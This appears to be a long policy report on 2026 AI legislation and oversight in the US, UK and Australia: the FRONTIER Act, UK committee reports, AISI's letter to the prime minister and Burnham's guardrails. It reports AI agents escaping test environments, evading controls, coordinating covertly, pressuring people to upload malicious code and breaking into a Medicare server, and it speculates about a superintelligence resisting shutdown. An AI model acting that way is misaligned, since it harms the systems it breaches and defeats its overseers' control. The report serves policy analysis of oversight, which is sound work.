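On 23 July, three members of each party introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contains the draft's rules on catastrophic risk. One of them, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The sponsors had already been working on the bill for months, but the incident gave them a concrete reason to make incident reports compulsory.

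The duties increase with the size of the developer. The table summarises the text of the U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Also publish and follow a risk plan; hire an auditor each year; register with the government |
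| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Also hire a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |

The bill treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping someone to make or release a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

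Fraud can qualify because the crimes include theft by false pretences. The definition could cover an AI agent that cloned voices and emptied bank accounts on its own, if a single incident cost more than $1 billion. It would not cover a gang that directed the same software, however much the gang stole.

A large developer's risk plan would have to explain how the company tests for dangerous abilities, protects its model weights and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The rules on internal use matter because an agent could escape before its release. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum standards for the plans. The under secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover smaller models if better training methods made them dangerous.

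Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. If the incident put lives at immediate risk, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Critical incidents include the theft of model weights, some kinds of deception by a model, and loss of control.

Unlike the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the FRONTIER Act does not define loss of control. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could have argued that it had not lost control of its agents, since it could contain them once it had identified them. A regulator could have replied that a company does not control agents it has not yet identified. The law would need to settle which definition applies, because a company deciding whether to report itself will be tempted to use the narrower one.

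The verifiers would judge whether a very large developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines the risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Drug regulators also compare benefits with risks, but they have trial results. Nobody has comparable data on loss of control, and a company that expects its model to cure cancer could claim benefits large enough to outweigh almost any risk.

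Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes verifiers because their methods can change with the technology, whereas detailed technical standards in a statute could not. The government could withdraw a verifier's licence for poor work. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would face less legal risk than a careless ordinary auditor does.

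The bill does not expressly require a company to carry out a verifier's recommendations. If the danger were imminent, though, the verifier would have to notify the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and then for renewable periods of 90 days after making a written finding. A person who wilfully broke such an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

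No other official, not even the president, could stop a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. In June the administration had used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock thinks this improvised decision showed the need for a proper procedure. The FRONTIER Act would supply one, with hearings and court review, but would also let a sceptical secretary do nothing. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, then commerce secretary, had generally signalled doubts about AI safety concerns.

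Obernolte hoped that the House Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing on the bill in November. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the bill after 23 July, but that copy dates from 9 September, so it is unclear whether the hearing took place.

### Which harms states may regulate

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The order could not repeal state laws, so supporters of a single national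 rule still needed Congress to pass one.

The two House proposals of 2026 differed in which state laws they would override. The June draft would have blocked for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The FRONTIER Act has no time limit, but would block only new state obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk.

| State rules on | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
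|---|---|---|
| Safety plans, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | Blocked for three years | Blocked with no end date |
| Summaries of training data | Blocked for three years | Probably allowed |
| Training methods that prevent sexual deepfakes of adults | Probably blocked for three years | Probably allowed |
| People who make or share deepfakes, or who use AI for fraud | Allowed | Allowed |

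A state might require developers to remove nude pictures from their training data to make sexual deepfakes harder to produce. The June draft would probably have blocked such a law because it concerned training, while the FRONTIER Act would probably leave it alone because the law is unrelated to catastrophic risk. Under either proposal, the state could still prosecute someone who made a deepfake of a neighbour.

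According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had three laws in mind: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three require frontier developers to publish safety information, and Illinois also requires outside audits. The June draft would have covered more laws, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

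Supporters of a single federal rule object to what they call a patchwork of state laws. Houchin said in June that the United States risked falling behind China because of "fifty different state laws" (quoted in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, 131 of which became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, says small companies suffer most when rules differ from state to state.

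CCIA also estimates that pre-emption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster use of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions.

The patchwork argument is weaker for catastrophic risk than for AI in general. Bullock describes the three state laws' transparency rules as substantially identical, and such laws mainly affect the few companies that train the largest models. His better argument for federal action is that states lack the staff and powers to enforce their own rules well. Illinois lets AI companies pay their auditors without expressly giving officials the power to regulate audits, so companies may come to prefer auditors who ask the fewest questions. In California, xAI complies with the law by publishing a short, general plan. Federal officials with the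 power to write detailed rules could demand more in both cases.

Opponents fear that Congress will remove state protections and put too little in their place. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that the technology industry would use the three-year freeze to attack state laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One of them, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he wanted states to keep authority over deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online, and the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

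Fiefia had nevertheless proposed a Utah law that would have made frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents. He defended such state laws by arguing that Congress had not acted. Congress had still not passed a federal safety law to replace them in February 2026, when the White House told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill. The bill then died in the state Senate.

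Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, suggested on the same panel that Congress match the strongest state protections. Trahan had moved in that direction on 19 November, when she outlined a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would override weaker state laws but let stricter ones stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she would also require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement. Trahan and Obernolte had argued five months earlier that both parties should write the law, but he had not agreed to the changes and she was considering going ahead without him.

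This compromise would satisfy many state legislators but might leave companies with almost as many different rules as before. Someone would also have to decide which laws were stricter. If a state required a brief incident report within 24 hours and federal law required a full one within 72, either could be seen as protecting the public better.

### The pressure on Congress and the administration's case

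The summer's break-ins by AI agents made some members impatient. According to ExecutiveGov, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in early September to speed up AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments. On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. One of them, Sam Liccardo of California, said Congress was repeating its mistake with social media by waiting for documented harm before acting.

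Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). An inquiry can uncover what happened in one case, but usually only after the public has learned that something went wrong. Hawley's 2025 bill would have given the government a regular way to obtain such information.

Trump did not want new safety rules. By 14 September he had said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*). Later that month he vowed never to "stifle" the technology (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*).

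The administration argues that the United States leads China in a race whose winner will dominate, and that heavy regulation would throw away this lead. In March the White House therefore asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It did not deny that AI could be dangerous, and senior officials spoke of balancing innovation and safety. A June order invited companies to share frontier models with the government before release, and the National Security Agency was to test the models' hacking abilities. The restriction on Fable 5 that month showed that the administration would act against a particular model when it saw a threat.

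This approach is faster, since a president can act in a day while Congress spends months dividing a draft among committees. But it relies on officials noticing the danger in time, and companies do not have to report it to them. Bullock says the Fable 5 episode apparently caught the government by surprise and gave Anthropic no due process. People who want AI to develop quickly also have reason to dislike such interventions, because companies cannot plan for them.

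On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit (September 2026) in *'Robust Internal Control'*.

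The companies had thus accepted the idea of outside checks, which is also central to the FRONTIER Act. However, a very large developer that refused to hire a verifier could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day under the Act, while a company that dismissed its auditor under the accord would face only embarrassment. Blumenthal had called President Biden's voluntary commitments of 2023 "unenforceable", and the same criticism could apply to Trump's.

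### The midterm elections and the proposed select panel

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House on 3 November to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. The FRONTIER Act and the other unfinished bills will lapse then, and members will have to reintroduce them.

The new majorities can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican help, but they cannot easily pass a law. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. To override a veto by Trump, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans. Republicans are more likely to support a bill that gives companies a single national rule than one that preserves stricter state laws, but Trahan's rewrite moves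 towards preserving those laws.

More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Because the result combines two subjects, it does not show that these voters were worried about loss of control. A voter angry about a data centre's effect on her electricity bill could have given the same answer as one who feared extinction. Liccardo treats the two subjects separately. Catastrophic risk is his priority, but he also planned a bill to give communities more power to negotiate with data centre developers.

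Democratic members also promised inquiries into surveillance, social media, Nvidia's chip sales to China, and how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members from both parties, plans to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, but as an informal group it has no power to summon witnesses.

A select panel on AI could have that power. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule one out. By November, according to Semafor, some incoming committee leaders were working against such a panel because it might take over part of their work. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over him. Schumer had not taken a position. Select committees often cannot send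 bills to the floor. Unless Jeffries gave the panel that right, it could study AI as a whole but would have to pass its proposals to the same committees that Obernolte and Trahan had divided their draft among.

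## September to December 2026: British committees and the prime minister take up loss of control

Before the summer of 2026, backbenchers did most of the talking about loss of control in Britain. On 7 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament how AI agents had acted beyond their instructions. Over the next twelve weeks two parliamentary committees asked for an AI bill, and then Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. By early December the government had promised to seek an international agreement but had not promised a bill.

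### The minister's statement on AI agents

Ministers use written statements to put something on the record without taking questions. In one of these, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) described incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported over the summer. In each case, people gave an agent a task and left it alone for hours or days, and the agent decided how to do the work.

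Some agents got round technical controls, in one case through a previously unknown flaw in an isolated test environment. Some reached real systems their operators had not meant them to reach. Others set up their own channels to coordinate with one another, or tried to get real people to do things such as upload malicious code.

AISI's place on this list is awkward because ministers rely on the institute to test other people's models. It had deliberately given its agents internet access. When it detected the incident, it stopped the work, investigated and published the results. It is now limiting internet access more tightly and monitoring its tests in real time.

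Narayan told MPs that all the incidents happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, and some models had been told they were in a simulation and still acted as if they were after reaching the real internet. He said that existing security practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

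That is reassuring about the summer's agents, but he also said that the organisations they affected had met their own countries' cybersecurity standards. Meeting those standards did not protect them, which is a reason to regulate the developers who run the tests, but the statement proposed no law to do so.

In September Narayan said that if AI capabilities advanced faster than the techniques to control them, this "could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security". He presented this only as a possibility, and the statement did not mention superintelligence or extinction. By the end of November AISI believed, with considerable doubt, that capabilities could be on course to outpace control techniques.

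Most of the measures he announced concerned security and resilience. The government committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and another to build a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It had also set aside £210 million for the cyber defences of public services and £90 million over three years for the wider economy. Ministers would consider whether official cybersecurity standards, a planned code of practice or technical guidance should cover autonomous AI more fully.

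Two months earlier, on 8 July, Narayan had focused more on industry. When the Business and Trade Committee asked him about Britain's theory of growth, he talked about buying chips from several suppliers, spreading AI to smaller firms and making the country less dependent on others. The contrast is partly due to the committee's questions, which were mainly about the economy, but the July incidents clearly also gave him a new subject to discuss.

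On the day of his statement, the same committee complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request. The institute then offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) said it needed the meeting to finish its inquiry.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about a race to build self-improving superintelligence. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, then wrote to Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to call for an international agreement, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Jones argued that governments had to step in whether or not such warnings were genuine.

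Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park asked the Foreign Office what it was discussing with other governments about regulating superintelligence. In a reply of 28 September, published by UK Parliament, Lord Wood of Anfield said that existing regulators dealt with most AI at the point of use. He mentioned AISI's work with its counterparts abroad and an international network on AI measurement that Britain chairs. He did not identify any talks with other governments about common rules.

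### The emergency shutdown power

Before his bill to ban superintelligence, Sobel had proposed a more limited measure, a "kill switch" amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. That bill was a natural place for the power because it already dealt with data centres. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, written after the attack on Hugging Face, he encouraged the House of Lords to take up the amendment in the autumn.

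Sobel wanted it to protect power, health and other essential services from autonomous AI. Peers had also shown interest in the idea, including Lord Markham in the January debate on a moratorium. Its appeal is that a minister could act quickly, before anyone had established who was to blame or whether the developer had broken a law.

The government rejected the idea that autumn. An article on Mondaq, a website that publishes lawyers' commentary, reports the decision but not the ministers' reasons. According to the article, a kill switch can work only if countries agree when and how to use it.

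Suppose an agent copies itself to rented computers in Slough, a town west of London with many data centres. A minister with Sobel's power could order the computers switched off. If the order covered the whole site, it might also cut off a hospital's records and a bank's payments, so the power would need to be precise. If the agent had sent another copy to Virginia, the British order would not stop that copy.

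These are reasons to draft the power carefully and to seek agreements with other countries, but they do not show that the power would be useless, since a government might be glad to stop even some of the copies. Sobel himself admitted a more basic limit: a superintelligent system would resist shutdown. He saw the switch as protection against weaker agents and a ban as the answer to stronger ones.

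### Two committees ask for an AI bill

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks...* (September 2026), treats the dangers of AI as a human rights issue. Mondaq quotes the committee on the "scale and seriousness" of the threats, and Sobel as saying that no country yet had laws fit for the purpose.

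Human rights law is better suited to current harms than to catastrophic ones. A woman shown in a sexual deepfake can point to her right to privacy, and a job applicant rejected by a biased system can complain of discrimination. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a person generally has to be a victim to bring a case against a public authority. The right to life would cover a catastrophe in principle, and it can oblige a state to protect people from known dangers, but a person would struggle to claim in court to be the victim of an AI system that does not exist. A new regulator could deal with both kinds of harm, provided Parliament gave it authority over how companies develop models as well as how people use them.

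The second committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee and chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, went into more detail about developers. In mid-November it published *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, which SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, has summarised. The committee wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and listed ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards. The examples in the table are illustrative.

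| Weakness | Example |
|---|---|
| No definitions of unacceptable harm or thresholds of risk | Each company sets its own limit and judges whether its model meets it |
| No legal power to gain access to models | AISI can test a model only if the developer agrees |
| No independent verification of safety claims | The public has to trust a company's account of its own tests |
| Too few controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | An agent escapes from a test before the model has any customers |
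| No compulsory, independently scrutinised assessment before the release of high-risk systems | A company releases a model that no outsider has examined |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | A company keeps quiet about an agent that almost escaped |
| No power to restrict or halt unsafe development and release | Officials know that a model is dangerous but cannot stop its release |
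| Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | People go on using copies of a model after its developer withdraws it |
| Inadequate liability and routes to redress | A fraud victim cannot tell whether the developer or the business using the model is responsible |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | An engineer who reports a danger risks breaking her contract |

Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. It also heard from former employees, who described commercial pressure and financial reasons to keep quiet. Both accounts could be true, because a company can sincerely promise not to release an unsafe model while deciding for itself what "unsafe" means.

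The committee wanted a new regulator, separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. Developers would also need to have a system reassessed if its abilities, safeguards or use changed substantially.

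There are good arguments for keeping the two bodies apart. Companies may show an adviser things they would hide from an inspector who can stop their work. A separate regulator could also have investigated AISI's own incident, which the institute investigated itself. But few people know how to test a frontier model, and the two bodies would compete for them. The regulator would also have to rely on AISI's judgement until it had experts of its own.

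The voluntary testing system had begun to look less dependable. In June, Lord Young of Acton argued that Anthropic's decision to let AISI test Claude Mythos Preview showed that companies had commercial reasons to be careful. Mondaq reports that Anthropic later decided not to submit a successor, Mythos 5.1, for testing before release. A company may have good reasons to stop cooperating, but a voluntary system does not require it to explain them.

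*Guardrails for Growth* presents safety more as a way to support economic growth than as a way to avoid extinction. The committee started from its own calculation, based on OECD estimates of productivity, that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argued that effective protections would make people and small businesses more confident about adopting AI, and that Britain could sell its skill in testing AI to other countries.

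This let the committee propose one framework for both kinds of harm. The powers to pause training and control releases apply most directly to loss of control. The proposals on liability, redress and the criminal misuse of AI would matter more to someone who had lost money to a voice-cloning scam. Requiring tests before release could help with both, since testers can check whether a model will edit photographs to make people appear naked and whether it tries to escape its test environment.

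One could support such tests without expecting an imminent catastrophe. In April Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, had told the Business and Trade Committee that AI companies "cry wolf all the time" to promote their products, and that she thought there was still time to develop ways of measuring AI. But she objected that companies could release anything to the public, which she compared to "an experiment that we cannot undo". She gave this evidence three months before the attack on Hugging Face, so it does not include her view of the attack.

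### Ben Lake's debate in the Commons chamber

On 19 November Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru led a backbench debate on the emerging risks of advanced AI, a subject he had raised in Westminster Hall the previous December. Before the November debate, he said he would ask the government to restrict "runaway machine intelligence", introduce binding rules for the most powerful systems and use the G20 presidency to seek international cooperation, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026).

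Lake argued in the debate that regulation had fallen behind the most powerful systems, though he acknowledged AI's benefits for the economy and science. The agents' break-ins had given him evidence he did not have in 2025. Davies mentions breaches of government systems in Australia and the United States as well as the attacks on companies.

Lake called it the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber, which is probably right if the description is read strictly. The December 2025 debate took place in Westminster Hall rather than the chamber, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025) records. On 20 May 2026 an MP asked a minister about existential risk and enforceable international standards, but that was an oral question, not a debate (reproduced by Westminster Brief). The longer debates on superintelligence in January were in the House of Lords.

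MPs had already discussed the subject in committees, in questions and in Westminster Hall, and Sobel had introduced his bill in September, so the claim would be wrong if it meant that they had never discussed it before. The difference was that Lake got time in the main chamber.

On 26 October, Mansfield (2026) had written in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that Lake would make much the same demands in the Commons that evening. That debate probably did not go ahead, since Lake could not then have called his November debate the first. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* also dates his debate to 19 November, although the same website had published the October notice. Urgent business often displaces backbench debates.

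### The prime minister's evidence on 30 November

Burnham first appeared before the Liaison Committee three days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). The chair, Dame Meg Hillier, asked about it at once. According to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), Burnham said that officials had followed a well-rehearsed plan and taken services offline to protect people's data. He said that regular payments were continuing and that he had ordered an investigation, a review of the lessons for other departments and a rapid check of the whole government's cyber defences.

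He first presented the use of AI tools as an inference. A few sentences later, without giving any new evidence, he said, "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* pointed out that nobody had established who was responsible.

Burnham also said that reports of AI-assisted attacks had risen sharply in November. Part of the rise may be real, but organisations could also have become better at recognising such attacks or quicker to blame AI. He did not say how officials decide that an attack is AI-assisted. The DWP attack was a reason to improve cyber defences, but criminals were directing the AI tools, so it was not evidence that AI was escaping human control.

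Byrne asked about loss of control directly. He said the urgent debate of the past month was about companies that had begun using AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop" (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He asked how the prime minister would protect the country from AI-enabled attacks and from systems that advanced faster than anyone's ability to keep them safe. Burnham called the session the start of "a new conversation about AI" and read from a letter AISI had sent him the day before.

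### How certain AISI was

AISI's two directors wrote the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), published on 30 November. The passages that Burnham and the press quoted contain claims of quite different strength.

AISI said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It said it was "highly uncertain" how far the trend would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement, but it thought this prospect had come much closer in recent months. It also said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations".

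Its conclusion was more cautious than many of the headlines. The directors believed that if development continued as it was, AI could outpace people's efforts to supervise and control it, and serious harm might follow. They remained "highly uncertain" even about whether this could happen. The quoted passages give no date or probability and do not mention extinction.

Burnham told MPs about his advisers' uncertainty, but 10 Downing Street left it out of the announcement it published afterwards, in which he said that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". Someone who read only the announcement would think his advisers were more certain than they were.

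These passages do not contradict the Lords committee's February 2024 forecast that existential risks would almost certainly not materialise within three years. But the committee had also thought ministers were too concerned with high-stakes risks, and the government's own testers were now warning it about one of those risks.

Some of AISI's evidence concerns cyberattacks. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI had found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every five months or less. At the first rate, the tasks become nearly three times as long in a year, and at the second, more than five times. The newest models had improved faster still. These findings measure what AI can do when someone asks it to hack, but not how often it would escape supervision or how well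 people could stop it.

Geoffrey Irving, who had recently left his post as AISI's chief scientist, went further. Sobel quotes him as saying that the best plan was to avoid building superintelligent AI for now, and that "the world should try hard to realise that plan".

### Four guardrails and the Manchester Compact

Burnham wanted other countries to agree on four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
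- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from people who would misuse it.

The first principle concerns loss of control. The fourth covers misuse and could include fraud and deepfakes, though it is the vaguest. The second and third would help with either kind of harm. Byrne wrote that his committee's report had set out many of these principles. That is fair, since the report had asked for incident reporting and independent verification two weeks earlier. But witnesses had also asked the US Senate for outside checks in 2023, so the overlap does not prove that Burnham took the ideas from Byrne.

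Burnham hopes to turn the guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts the G20 leaders in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, but he acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act. AISI was to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

President Trump was the most obvious obstacle to a G20 compact, because the G20 works by consensus and he had dismissed the need for international guardrails. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that the American counterpart of AISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. A compact that every member accepted might have to be weak, but a stronger one without the United States would not cover most of the leading developers.

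China is also a member. In December the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, supported talking to Beijing about managing AI, even though she regards China as a security risk. Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia jelentette veszély valós* (2026) reports that she also wanted independent evaluators to examine new AI before its release. In the newspaper's Hungarian version, she calls recursive self-improvement imminent. That is much stronger than AISI's wording, although the translation may account for some of the difference.

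Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The committee needs no new law, and it could settle disputes between departments or decide to include an AI bill in the government's programme. LBC reported that he admitted to MPs that he had needed persuading to give the AI minister a seat in the Cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had.

The Financial Times wrote that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought that only the DWP attack and AISI's letter had made him take AI seriously. The order of events fits that explanation, but Burnham had also just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he had acknowledged the risks of AI in September. People outside Downing Street can't know how much each of these mattered.

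Narayan's language had changed as well. In the December 2025 debate he did not mention extinction. A year later, Times Radio asked him about an expert kept awake at night by the possibility of human extinction, and he replied, "I'm incredibly worried about it." In the same answer, quoted in LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*, he also talked about Britain's dependence on foreign technology companies and the need to build AI at home. That week he also advised people to open a second bank account in case of an attack.

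### What ministers promised in law

The table shows how much of the government's programme would bind anyone.

| Subject | What the government offered by early December | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on essential services | To pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which also covers data centres and IT providers | Binding once the bill becomes law |
| Attacks on government services | An amendment promising a review of whether the bill should cover them | Binding, but only to hold a review |
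| Tests of frontier models | AISI's help with independent evaluation | None; companies can refuse |
| Incident reports and independent checks by developers | A Manchester Compact in 2027 | G20 agreements do not normally bind their members in law |
| Emergency shutdown of AI | None; the government rejected the power | None |
| Rules on developing the most powerful models | No bill | None |

The one bill Burnham promised to pass puts duties mainly on the organisations an AI agent might attack. A hospital or a data centre would have to protect itself and report serious attacks. The agent's developer would have no new duty to test it, contain it or tell anyone it had escaped.

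Downing Street also said the Budget had put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The money could make AISI better at finding dangers, but it would not give the institute the power to demand access to a model.

Burnham asked companies to be transparent. On the day Burnham gave evidence, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the company would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to make it safer. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of doing business there. Britain could do that without waiting for the G20, but a company might then withhold its newest models from the British market.

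In *Guardrails for Growth*, the committee asked ministers to publish their aims for the G20 within three months, including options for a treaty, and said that seeking an agreement must not delay safeguards at home. The government's formal response would normally be due in January 2027. Mondaq expects the next King's Speech in late 2027 at the earliest, so an AI bill announced there would reach Parliament around the time of the G20 leaders' summit in Manchester.

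## Australia, Canada, the European Union and India

On 10 November 2026, Australia's government announced that it would make safety rules for frontier AI compulsory. One of OpenAI's agents had broken into a government health website in June, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for three months. In Canada, witnesses warned MPs about superintelligence, and the government pointed mainly to its research spending. The European Union had covered loss of control in its rules for AI companies a year before the agents' break-ins. India's government names loss of control as a risk in its guidelines, while members of its Parliament have proposed laws on deepfakes.

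### Australia before the breach

An Australian Senate committee concluded in November 2024 that AI could cause "catastrophic harm" because people did not fully understand its capabilities, as Muscat (2024) reported in *Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety*. The committee called for economy-wide laws on high-risk uses of AI. The government replied 16 months later, in April 2026, and likened AI to electricity, another general-purpose technology (Australian Government, 2026). British ministers had used much the same description to argue for regulating AI at the point of use.

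By the summer the government had decided on compulsory standards, after earlier preferring voluntary ones, according to the law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. A new Office of AI opened on 15 July to design the standards and turn them into law. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* mentions energy and water rules for large data centres, copyright protection for Australian creators, and encouraging companies to train AI in Australia. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, the industry minister, Tim Ayres, said the standards would ensure AI investments were "on Australia's terms". These aims had more to do with foreign investment than with AI escaping control.

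Both Houses of Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). Three opposition politicians claimed it as their side's initiative in a statement that day (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Neither the standards nor the committee was a response to the Medicare breach, because OpenAI knew about the breach but the government did not yet.

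### An agent in the Medicare portal

Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In June 2026, while evaluating an unreleased model, OpenAI assigned one of its agents to research medical spending. The agent had fewer safeguards than the models OpenAI sells to the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, partly from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to Parliament in November.

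Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a website where Services Australia publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI later told the agency that the model had found a way to send the server instructions through the public reporting page, without a password or an account. The model read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, created a small test file, and collected both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached patients' records, deleted anything or kept a way to get back in.

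The agents that attacked Hugging Face a few weeks later were taking a hacking test. This one had an ordinary research task, the kind a health economist might give an assistant, and it broke into a server because the information it was looking for was not public. Better isolation would have stopped this agent as well as the others. But a research agent can't do much useful work without internet access, so isolation is a less convenient remedy here.

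OpenAI began reviewing past training and testing after the Hugging Face attack, and found the breach during that review. The table shows how long people took to find out.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
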